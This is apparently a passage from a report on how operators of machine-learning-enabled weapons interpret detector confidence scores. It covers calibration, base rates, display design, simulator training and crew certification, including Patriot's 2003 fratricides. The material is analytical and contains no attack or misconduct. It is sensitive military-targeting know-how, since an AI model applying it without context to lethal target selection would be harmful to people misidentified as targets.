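Suppose a score of 0.95 did mean a 95% chance that the box contains an armoured vehicle, and that one in ten armoured vehicles in the area belongs to an ally. If the detector scores allied and enemy vehicles alike, the chance that the box contains an enemy armoured vehicle is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. The operator and commander would still have to consider surrender and nearby civilians, which the score does not cover.

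A 95% confidence score may not mean that the model is right 95% of the time, because the softmax and sigmoid formulas only guarantee a number between 0 and 1. Testers have to measure whether that number matches how often the model is right.

### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if every score equals the share of outputs with that score that are right. For example, out of 100 outputs that score 0.8, 80 should be right. A model is overconfident if fewer are right than its scores imply, and underconfident if more are.

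To check whether a model's confidence scores match how often it is correct, testers run it on images whose contents they know, sort the outputs into bins by score, and compare the mean score in each bin with the share of correct outputs. They can plot the results on a reliability diagram, with the score along the bottom and the share correct up the side. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, while those for an overconfident model fall below it.

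The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin, testers multiply the bin's share of all the cases by the gap between accuracy and mean score, ignoring whether the gap is positive or negative. They then add up the results:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − mean score in bin|

The table shows the calculation for an invented detector that draws 1,000 boxes.

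| Score bin | Boxes | Mean score | Boxes that are right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of boxes × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| All | 1,000 | | 720 | | | ECE = 0.115 |

On average, the scores differ by 11.5 percentage points from the detector's actual accuracy. The gap is largest in the bin with the highest scores, where an operator is most likely to trust the detector.

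For a detector, "accuracy" in this table means precision, the share of boxes that are right. Testers also have to decide how closely a box must fit an object to count as right, and *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) notes that this choice affects the measured calibration. Missed objects have no score, as *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) explains, so they are left out of the calculation. A detector could miss half the trucks in a forest and still have an ECE of zero. Large numbers of boxes with scores near zero can also distort the figure, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), so a low ECE may be due in large part to boxes that no operator would see.

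Calibration, like recall, can differ between types of terrain. Suppose half of the 500 boxes in the top bin came from desert, where 240 of 250 were right, and half from forest, where 160 of 250 were right. A score of about 0.95 would be close to the actual rate of correct boxes in the desert (96%) but far above the rate in the forest (64%).

A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 2% of the objects in an area are targets, a model that gives every object a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but does not help an operator find the targets.

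### What temperature scaling can repair

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated. Their explanation was that a large network can learn to classify nearly all its training images correctly, after which further training can still improve its results on the training measure by raising its confidence scores. Most of the networks they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%.

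Temperature scaling corrects much of this by dividing every raw output by the same number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax formula. With T = 2, the raw outputs in the first table become 2.5, 0.75 and 0.5, and the score for "armoured vehicle" falls from 0.95 to 0.76. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images they kept out of training. T is usually above 1 because these classifiers are commonly overconfident, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes. For one image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested, the method cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

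Dividing every raw output by the same number does not change which is largest, so a classifier that mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle will still do so, but with a lower score. The method cannot add a missing label to the list or find a truck that the detector missed. It cannot correct the scores in the desert and forest example either, because a single temperature that lowered the top scores to about 0.80 would make them too low in the desert and still too high in the forest.

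Temperature scaling can also change which boxes the display shows. A box with a sigmoid score of 0.65 falls to 0.58 when T = 2, so it disappears from a screen with a threshold of 0.6 unless someone also lowers the threshold. An operator who trained on the old scores would see fewer boxes and might wrongly conclude that there was less to find.

### Why rare targets make high scores less reliable

Suppose an area contains 1,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. A model flags 95% of the targets and 5% of everything else:

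- correct alerts: 95% of 20 = 19
- false alerts: 5% of 980 = 49
- share of alerts that are right: 19 ÷ (19 + 49) = 19 ÷ 68 = 28%.

Of all the objects, 2% are targets, and this proportion is called the base rate. Most of the alerts are wrong because targets are rare, as in the earlier example of the valley with few armoured vehicles.

The chance that an object scored at 0.95 is a target can fall in the same way, even if the model was perfectly calibrated during testing. Suppose half the objects in the test were targets. Of the objects that scored 0.95, 95% were targets, a ratio of 19 to 1. Because the test contained as many targets as other objects, a target was 19 times as likely as another object to get that score.

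Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the base rate by multiplying the odds before seeing the score by the strength of the evidence, which gives the odds after seeing it. In the new area, the odds beforehand are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 19 to 49, which is a chance of 19 ÷ 68, or 28% again.

| Share of objects that are targets | Chance that an object with a score of 0.95 is a target |
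|---|---|
| 50% (as in the test) | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 1% | 16% |

If 2% of objects are targets, the score would have to be about 0.999 to restore a 95% chance that an object is a target. A second piece of evidence is usually easier to get than a score that high. If an independent sensor gave evidence as strong as the original score, the odds would rise to 361 to 49 (19 × 19 to 49), or a chance of about 88%. A second drone running the same detector would add much less, because its evidence would not be independent of the first drone's.

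When targets are common, the score instead understates the chance that an object is a target. In a column of vehicles where nine out of ten are targets, a score of 0.70 from the same test means about a 95% chance that the vehicle is a target. An operator who had learned to distrust scores below 0.9 would reject many real targets in that column.

The calculation assumes that the model responds to targets and other objects as it did in the test, and that only their proportions have changed. It also needs an estimate of the base rate, which a commander may know only roughly. A rough estimate is still useful because base rates of 2% and 20% lead to very different decisions.

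### How scores go wrong in new conditions

In practice the objects often look different as well. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by distorting images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of severity. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased. With no correction, a standard classifier had an ECE of at least 29% on the worst quarter of the distorted versions of one image collection. Temperature scaling reduced that figure to 18%, and averaging the scores of ten separately trained networks reduced it to 11%. In a separate test on predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse when the data differed from the training data.

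Newer detectors have the same weakness. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested two object detectors for self-driving cars, one using cameras and the other lidar, which measures distance with a laser. It compared normal road scenes with scenes artificially corrupted in ten ways. The corrections in the table work separately on each type of object. Isotonic regression fits a rising, step-shaped curve that converts old scores to new ones. The last method in the table also adjusts a score according to how closely the object resembles the training data.

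| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Isotonic regression, adjusted for resemblance to training data | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

All the corrections still helped in corrupted scenes, but none kept the error as low as in normal scenes. With temperature scaling, the camera detector was worse calibrated in corrupted scenes than it was in normal scenes without any correction. Location also affected the error. When Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, the error was 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with the adjusted version. The adjustment made more difference there than in the corrupted scenes.

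Research on military and overhead images has produced similar results. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which uses radar images of military vehicles, identifies viewing angle, background and clutter as common causes of inaccurate scores. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that existing methods for analysing satellite images tended to be overconfident in cloudy areas.

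The meaning of a confidence score also depends on the sensor. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) tested software that detects drones. At scores around 0.55, the infrared model was overconfident, while methods that combined infrared with an ordinary camera were underconfident. An operator who switched between the infrared and combined feeds would have to interpret the same score differently.

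The clearest military example comes from a US Air Force test, which Defense One described in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had learned from images of a single surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. According to Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time while its confidence was 90%. These are round figures from his remarks, but a gap of about 65 points is much larger than any average in the table.

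ARI argues that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to identify failures of this kind. That is probably true of an operator who has only the score. But anyone who knew that the training images showed missiles from an oblique angle could have seen that the new view was from overhead and distrusted the score for that reason.

### How people respond to displayed confidence

Studies agree that displaying a model's confidence affects people but disagree about whether it helps them. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who saw an AI's confidence levels followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes earlier research that found no evidence that confidence scores made people's decisions more accurate. Both results are plausible, because a score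 can help only if the model's mistakes tend to have low scores, and even then it adds little if people already find those cases suspicious.

A low score can work as a warning. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low displayed confidence reduced users' agreement with the AI and made them take longer. A clinician usually has the extra time, but an operator with ten seconds may not.

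High scores can make people surer of themselves without good reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI's advice was right made a difference of only about 0.1 points. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found in a randomised experiment that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's, and that the effect could last after the AI was removed. For most people, this made their own confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. A crew that has worked for months with an overconfident detector might therefore stay overconfident when it has to search by eye.

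The design of the display also matters. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compared two ways of showing target-recognition probabilities on a simulated military map. Users understood the situation better when a label always showed the probabilities than when they had to move a pointer over a dot to see them, though the study had few users. But in a target identification task described in a review by Australia's defence research agency, DST Group, people did worse with a symbol for uncertainty plus a written confidence level than with the symbol alone. The review suggests information overload as a possible reason, and warns that users who are satisfied with a display do not necessarily understand the situation better.

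### Words and short lists instead of numbers

A display could replace the number with a verbal band such as "low", "medium" or "high". Bands are quick to read and don't imply that 0.93 and 0.95 differ in any important way, but they can hide large differences. Suppose "high" covers every score above 0.9 from the model whose test contained equal numbers of targets and other objects. Where only 2% of objects are targets, an object scored 0.91 has a 17% chance of being a target and one scored 0.99 has a 67% chance, but the display would show "high" for both. Two operators may also understand "high" differently unless their course defines it.

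A prediction set lists every label that remains plausible. To build one, engineers take labelled images kept out of training and find a cutoff that the correct label's score reaches in, say, 95% of them. The display then lists every label that scores at or above that cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.12, the vehicle whose score fell to 0.76 after temperature scaling would appear as "armoured vehicle or tractor", because "tractor" scores 0.13 and "civilian truck" only 0.10.

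A prediction set tells the operator what to check, such as whether the object has a gun or a tow bar. But its 95% chance of including the correct label is an average over images like those the engineers used, and it may not hold in new terrain or for a particular type of vehicle. The set also cannot include a label that the model does not have. Long lists would slow operators down, so a service should time crews with such a display before adopting it.

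### Rules that instructors can teach

Scores are usually more trustworthy for ranking boxes than as percentages. *Query-based Hard-Image Retrieval for Object Detection at Test Time* (2022) found that the detectors it tested were overconfident at most scores, but that boxes with higher scores were still more often right. Operators do not need the formulas to make use of this. They could learn rules such as these:

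- Check the highest-scoring boxes first, but do not skip the check because the score is high.
- Compare scores only within the same detector, sensor and type of object.
- Know which common local vehicles are missing from the model's list of labels, and expect them to appear under the wrong name.
- Ignore the percentage if testers have not tried the model in this terrain, in this weather and from this angle.
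- Get the commander's estimate of how common targets are before the mission, and read the scores with that in mind.
- When there is time, judge the picture before looking at the score.
- Keep searching areas without boxes.

Students probably need to practice applying the rule about base rates, because the arithmetic is easy to accept in a classroom and easy to forget at a console. An instructor could print the 68 alerts from the earlier example as cards, mark each one 0.95, and have students decide which to accept before turning them over. Students would find that the model had mislabeled 49 of them. A second set, with real targets on nine cards out of ten, would keep students from concluding that they should always reject the model's labels.

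### Whether to show operators the score

The case for showing scores is that an operator with many boxes to check can start with the most promising ones and take more care over doubtful ones. Hidden scores still affect what the operator sees, because only boxes that score above a threshold appear. Without the scores, a box that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily.

The argument against displaying confidence scores is that a percentage looks more exact than it is and can stay high even in the conditions where the model fails. In the Air Force test, displaying the scores would have made a bad detector look trustworthy. An operator under time pressure also has little chance to adjust the score for terrain and base rate.

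The best way to show a confidence score probably depends on the operator's job. Analysts and mission planners have time to use exact scores, provided they also have the reliability table for the relevant conditions. For an operator who has to decide in seconds, two or three bands based on test results would be more practical. The course could define "high" as "about eight in ten of these boxes were right in forest tests". The display should also warn the operator when the weapon is outside the tested conditions, and drop the bands if nobody has measured how often the boxes in each band are right there. It could still rank the boxes by score, though new conditions can make that ranking unreliable too.

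A service can test this choice instead of relying on operators' preferences. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends comparing the accuracy and uncertainty of a system's information with what users need in different operating conditions, and measuring whether users understand that information during realistic spikes in workload. Testers could show similar crews the same images with exact scores, bands or plain boxes, and compare how often each group relies on the system too much or too little. Some images should come from conditions where the scores are known to be too high, because a display that helps only when the model is well calibrated could do harm when it is not.

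## Training in simulators and synthetic environments

Crews can practise reading a detector's bounding boxes and confidence scores in a simulator, but only if the simulated detector makes the same kinds of mistakes as the real one. It has to produce false alarms, misses and misleading scores where the real detector would.

### Live, virtual, constructive and embedded training

Armed forces classify simulation by which parts are real. In live training, real people use real equipment in the field, usually with simulated fire. In virtual training, real people use simulated equipment, such as a mock cockpit. In constructive training, software simulates both the people and the equipment, such as an enemy battalion that a headquarters fights on a map.

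Many exercises mix real soldiers, people in simulators and computer-generated units. *REALITY CHECK* (Marino, 2025) describes a US Army prototype for forward observers, who direct artillery and mortar fire. The observer's headset shows all three groups in the same landscape, and the observer can call in fire on any of them.

Mixing real and simulated elements is harder with a learned model. A real drone's camera cannot capture a computer-generated truck, so engineers have to add the truck another way. They can insert it into the video before the detector processes it, which tests how the model responds, or draw a box on the operator's screen, which only imitates the model's response.

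Embedded training runs exercises on the operational equipment itself. Amit Kapadia, an Army simulation engineer, said in April 2026 that commanders wanted training built into cockpits and ground vehicles instead of "separate boxes" (Magnuson, 2026, *Army Moving Toward ‘Embedded Training’ to Blend Live, Simulated Exercises*). The Army was still working out how to connect embedded training to sensors and command systems.

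This approach suits machine-learning-enabled weapons because the console contains the current model, threshold and display, so the crew does not practise on an outdated copy. But it occupies equipment that the unit may need, and a simulated target on a working console could lead to a real shot unless the training mode is obvious and blocks the weapon from firing.

### Three ways to reproduce a model's mistakes

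| Design | Inputs | Output on the crew's screen | Main costs | False lesson it can teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fielded model with recorded sensor data | Recordings from missions or test ranges, with the right answers | The model's real boxes and scores | Collecting, labelling and clearing recordings for use | The model fails only where it has failed before |
| Fielded model with computer-generated scenes | Simulated terrain, vehicles, weather and sensors | The model's real response to artificial images | Building scenes, updating them and checking them against real images | Mistakes caused by the graphics also happen in the field |
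| Stand-in for the model | Error rates from tests, and the true identity of each simulated object | Invented boxes and scores | Little computing, but extensive testing to get good error rates | Mistakes are equally likely everywhere |

Recorded data give the best evidence of what a particular model version does with real images. However, the operator cannot fly around a truck to see its other side, because the camera never went there. Someone also has to know what each detection box really contained, which may not have been checked after a combat mission.

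Training also depends on which recordings are saved. The National Academies' 2023 report on US Air Force testing, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, notes that some self-driving systems save data mainly when the software and the driver disagree. A military library of training recordings built this way would include false labels that operators rejected but omit those they accepted, which are the most useful for training. Saving a random sample of ordinary detections and checking what they showed would help fill this gap.

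Computer-generated scenes let the operator fly anywhere, in any weather, and the software knows what every object is. The weakness is that generated images differ from real ones. The detector might easily find objects under simulated netting with a repeated texture, and artificial snow might cause mistakes that real snow does not. The scenery also goes out of date. An Army research briefing on the website of NTSA, a training and simulation association, describes updating terrain models as cumbersome, because the models are static while the real world changes constantly.

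The National Academies recommend that the Air Force invest in synthetic data to retrain models when real examples are scarce. This is sensible, but if a crew simulator uses the same graphics software that produced the training images, the detector could perform better in the simulator than it will in the field, and the difference would be easy to overlook.

Testers can measure the gap between the simulator and reality by rebuilding recorded scenes in the simulator and running the same detector on both versions. The error rates can match even when the detector fails on different scenes. Suppose it makes a mistake in 40 of 200 recordings and in 40 of the 200 copies, an error rate of 20% for each. If only 10 scenes cause a mistake in both versions, the copies are a poor guide to where the detector fails, because two unrelated sets of 40 would overlap in about 8 scenes by chance (200 × 0.2 ×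 0.2).

A stand-in imitates the model's output without running the model. The simulator stores what each object really is. If the object is a tractor, for example, the simulator draws a random number to decide whether to label it "armoured vehicle". A stand-in can run on a laptop, and a school can use it without holding a secret model. Instructors can also decide exactly when a mistake happens.

### Why scattered errors mislead trainees

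A simulated stand-in for a detector can have the right overall error rate and still teach operators to check the wrong things. Suppose the real detector gets 100 of 1,000 labels wrong, mostly in fog, and the stand-in makes errors at the same 10% rate but at random. Operators who train with the stand-in might not learn to check labels more carefully in fog.

| Weather | Labels | Wrong labels from the real detector | Wrong labels from the stand-in, on average |
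|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 200 | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) |
| Clear | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

An operator has time to check 200 labels and catches every mistake among them. With the real detector, checking every label made in fog catches 80 mistakes, while checking one label in five regardless of weather catches about 20. With the simulator's stand-in, both methods catch about 20. Trainees therefore have no reason to learn the better method, and instructors cannot tell from the scores who is using it.

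Errors can also cluster around one type of vehicle. A detector that confuses one type of crane lorry with a rocket launcher could mislabel all five lorries in a convoy for the same reason. An operator who assumed that each label had an independent 10% chance of being wrong would calculate the chance of five wrong labels as 1 in 100,000, and would see the five matching labels as near-certain proof.

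If a stand-in draws a new random number for every video frame, its false boxes flicker. A real detector can hold the same wrong label for minutes, because the picture changes little between frames. Trainees who practice with the stand-in may therefore come to assume that a steady box is correct.

Engineers can improve a stand-in by setting a separate error rate for each set of conditions and making each mistake persist for the same object. Estimating the separate rates takes a lot of test data. Four types of terrain, four of weather, four distances and ten types of vehicle make 640 combinations. With 12,800 test labels, each combination would have an average of only 20, and an error rate of 5% would produce an average of one mistake per combination. Testers would have to merge some combinations, which could hide a serious weakness in one of them.

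### An experiment with scripted confidence scores

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested people with a similar stand-in. Both researchers work for the simulator company CAE, which paid for the study. The 28 participants, half of them military pilots, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets designed to work with crewed fighters.

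Each of the four missions had five radar signals that came from either real air defences or decoys. A tablet showed a confidence score for each signal, and participants were to treat any score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters controlled which scores were misleading. Participants could inspect the data from each aircraft's sensors before deciding, and learned afterwards whether they had been right.

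Participants followed the recommendations more often, and identified the signals more accurately, in missions where the advice was good throughout or at the start. They rated their trust at 3.82 out of 5 in those missions and 2.37 in the others. When the quality of the advice changed partway through a mission, their trust did not change significantly. The paper's text and design table give different orders of good and bad advice for two missions, so this last result needs replicating.

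If the result holds, instructors should vary when the mistakes occur. A crew whose exercises always begin with a reliable detector might keep trusting it after the weather changes. The experiment also gave participants the right answer soon after each decision, which operators may never get in combat. It measured decisions inside the simulator and did not test whether the practice improved later work with real aircraft.

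### Measuring how much live training a simulator saves

The transfer effectiveness ratio measures how much live training a simulator replaces:

ratio = (live hours needed without the simulator − live hours needed after using it) ÷ simulator hours

If 5 simulator hours reduce the live training that crews need from 10 hours to 7, the ratio is (10 − 7) ÷ 5 = 0.6 live hours saved per simulator hour. A service should assign crews at random to train with or without the simulator, and both groups have to reach the same standard.

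The saving usually shrinks as simulator time increases. The table continues the example with invented figures.

| Simulator hours | Live hours still needed | Overall ratio | Live hours saved per extra simulator hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | | |
| 5 | 7.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 5.8 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

If a live hour costs $2,000 and a simulator hour costs $500, an extra simulator hour saves money only if it replaces more than a quarter of a live hour. Suppose the first five simulator hours cost $2,500 and save $6,000 by replacing three live hours, but the next five cost the same and save only $2,000 by replacing one. The average over all ten is still 0.40 live hours replaced per simulator hour, so a service that looked only at that figure could buy too much simulator time.

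The ratio can also be negative. If trainees learned habits in a simulator that instructors then had to correct, and 5 simulator hours raised the live training they needed from 10 hours to 11, the ratio would be −0.2.

For machine-learning-enabled weapons, a high ratio of live training time saved to simulator time can be misleading. Suppose crews finish live training when they can find and strike a target that the detector labels correctly. Crews who have learned to accept every label may reach this standard sooner, so a simulator with a flawless detector could have a higher ratio than one with realistic mistakes. A service should therefore also measure over-reliance and under-reliance in both groups, using recordings of the real model that the crews have not seen.

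### The US Army's synthetic training programme

The Army began developing its Synthetic Training Environment in 2017 to connect live, virtual and constructive training. It planned a first usable version by 2021 and a complete one by 2023. By July 2025 soldiers were using some parts, according to Marino, but the full system was still in development.

One part is the Reconfigurable Virtual Collective Trainer, a set of simulators in which aircraft and vehicle crews practise working together. In 2023 the Army awarded a $500 million production contract and planned to start fielding the trainers in fiscal 2024 (Defense Daily, 2023, *Army To Begin Fielding New RVCT Training Simulators In FY ‘24*). By August 2026, "outstanding concerns" had led the Army to have one of its laboratories redesign the software and equipment for the Apache helicopter version in 90 days (Skelley, 2026, *Lab integrates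 collective trainer architecture in rapid prototype success*).

The laboratory reports that pilots who tried the prototype in July liked it, and that one called it "40,000 times better", but it gives no measurements of learning. Planned improvements include realistic radio communications, simulated drones, and better rendering of the sensor picture and the view from the window. The better rendering would help crews compare a sensor image with what they can see, but neither Skelley nor Marino describes any work on reproducing a learned model's mistakes.

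### Preparing pilots to supervise the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that AI software can fly while a safety pilot on board is ready to take over. The US defence research agency DARPA used it to test learned models for air combat. These models controlled the aircraft's movements, so supervising them differs from checking a detector's labels.

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the first AI flights, in December 2022, revealed some differences from the simulations but no major problems. In January 2023 the Air Force Test Pilot School used simulators to study how well pilots and the AI worked together. Pilots also flew in L-29 training jets with sensors that recorded their physical responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI.

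DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the project had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023. The Air Force Research Laboratory said its team could update the AI and fly it again within hours. Rapid updates help engineers, but a pilot who has practised with one version in a simulator may soon be supervising another.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 and came within 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is good evidence that the flights were safe, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much the simulator work helped. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials also withheld the AI's win-loss record.

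In a 2025 project called Have Remy, test pilot students and Lockheed Martin developed AI to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that the students previewed the software they would supervise by sitting in a simulator cockpit and watching the best versions perform the planned manoeuvres. They then took at least five versions on about six live flights, in which a real aircraft evaded simulated missiles.

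The AI mostly behaved as the crews expected, but it sometimes used manoeuvres that a fighter pilot would not recognise as a standard way to evade a missile. On one flight it turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A supervising pilot has to decide quickly whether such a manoeuvre is a fault or merely unusual, and watching the software beforehand gives the pilot some basis for judging.

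The X-62A has been less useful for practice with sensor errors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, reports that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents at the time. An upgrade is adding radar and other sensors (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*).

Another experiment that DARPA partly funded tested a system for guiding pilots' attention while they monitored simulated autonomy in a moving aircraft. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) found that the system improved task performance, increased trust and reduced workload.

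### Preparing units to operate uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force made its Experimental Operations Unit equivalent to a squadron in June 2025 and assigned it to work out how to use collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). The unit is at Nellis Air Force Base, which has a centre for simulating air battles, and planned to check its simulated results in real flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’* (2025).

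*F-35 Pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* (Naval Aviation News, 2026) describes a similar Navy demonstration, in which F-35 pilots in a simulator controlled several simulated CCAs from touch-screen tablets. The Navy says pilots can fly more missions in the simulator in a week than they could on outdoor ranges in a year. This allows repeated practice, but the number of missions doesn't show whether the simulated CCAs make realistic mistakes.

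Live flights followed quickly. In April 2026, members of the Air Force unit, rather than test pilots, operated a YFQ-44A drone at Edwards (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*). An F-22 pilot controlled one from the air for the first time in early October (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). By 3 December, four Collaborative Combat Aircraft had flown to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise.

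*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall expects trust to come from simulations and exercises. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett of the experimental unit making a similar point about Emerald Flag. However, a run of successful flights builds trust whether or not the software can handle harder conditions. The accounts of these events report flights and milestones, but not transfer ratios or rates of over-reliance.

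### What simulation can show about rare failures

Suppose a detector makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 10,000 labels. An operator who reviews 200 labels a week would see it about once a year. A simulator can present it five times in an afternoon, so instructors can see whether crews notice it, how long they take to react, and whether the procedure for stopping an attack works. The spacecraft experiment found that students who had practised with an automated aid's failures caught more of them. Crews also need long sessions in which almost nothing goes wrong, or they will learn to expect a mistake every few minutes and never practise staying alert.

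Simulation is much weaker evidence of how often a failure will happen in war, because the scenario's designers choose the weather, the vehicles and the enemy's tactics. A million simulated patrols could all use the same camouflage netting. FAA (2022), a briefing on trust in autonomous systems, reports that by January 2020 Waymo's self-driving software had driven tens of billions of miles in simulation and 20 million on public roads, but cautions that miles alone are not enough.

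The National Academies explain that simulators can reproduce a distribution shift if engineers anticipated it or have already seen it in use. A service can record new failures and quickly turn them into exercises for other crews, but the first crew to meet a new failure will not have practised for it specifically. Instructors can still prepare that crew by including a few system mistakes that the briefing did not mention and having operators practise stopping an attack before they know what has gone wrong.

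## How crews are tested and certified

After the course and simulator training, a military service must test whether the crew can do the job. The US Army's tests for Patriot crews and the US Air Force's tests for MQ-9 crews are two examples for highly automated weapons. The MQ-9 is a large armed drone that a pilot and a sensor operator fly from a ground station.

The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Aircrew Training* (2023) distinguishes qualification from certification. An examiner qualifies a person by finding, in a formal evaluation, that they met the standard, and a commander then certifies that the person may do the work. The Air Force still uses this distinction. Its April 2026 manual for the RQ-4, an unarmed reconnaissance drone, defines both terms the same way (U.S. Air Force, 2026).

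### Patriot's twelve gunnery tables

Patriot crews work through 12 gunnery tables, which are numbered stages of training and testing. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) outlines one battalion's programme. Tables I to IV cover basic skills, V to VIII intermediate skills and IX to XII advanced skills, followed by sustainment training. The Army's manual for the programme is FM 3-01.86, according to a reading list in RallyPoint's *Patriot Master Gunner*.

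Table VIII matters most to a commander because passing it qualifies a unit to deploy. The U.S. Army's *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification* describes a battalion at Fort Hood that spent several weeks sleeping and working in a mock deployed environment before completing its certification. The master evaluator, a sergeant first class, served in the same battalion. The later tables test larger groups. *Train as you Fight* (Neff, 2017) shows a battery practising launcher reloading during Table XII, the collective advanced certification.

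Completing a training programme guarantees little about how a crew will perform in combat. In spring 2003, US Patriot units made 11 engagements. Nine hit ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement, and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

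The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares say that replaying the mistakes of 2003 is not enough, because the next ones will be different. In 2005 and 2006, they watched a unit train on new Patriot software. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives, so a certificate based on completed events would have hidden the shortfall.

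### An MQ-9 crew's first year

The Air Force publishes its MQ-9 rules in enough detail to show how crew members are trained and qualified, from their first course on, and how they can lose a qualification.

Crews learn the basic job during initial qualification at a formal training unit. Pilots first complete more general drone training, which around 2019 included about two and a half months of qualification training and a month of fundamentals, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards*. On the MQ-9 course, students fly under an instructor's direct supervision until they pass an evaluation. Pilots must also pass an instrument evaluation.

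Graduates then join a squadron and train for its missions. They should normally finish within 90 days, or 150 days in the Air National Guard, the reserve and special operations. They practise responding to weapon malfunctions, jamming and enemy air defences in the simulator. The training ends when the squadron commander certifies them or an examiner passes them in a formal evaluation.

Crew members who will be combat mission ready, the higher of two mission statuses, also have 180 days to convince a board that they understand the squadron's assigned mission. The board should include the squadron commander or operations officer, a weapons officer and an intelligence officer. It could ask a crew what its detector tends to get wrong, though the manual doesn't require this. A more senior commander may let the squadron accept the mission training or combat flights instead of the board.

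### Who examines and what fails a crew

Squadron and group commanders choose the flight examiners. The U.S. Air Force (2022) rules for Air Combat Command's evaluation programme include some protection against examiners who go easy on colleagues. Examiners from outside the unit check how the unit's own examiners construct and run evaluations, and a separate scheme is meant to keep grading objective regardless of the examinee's rank.

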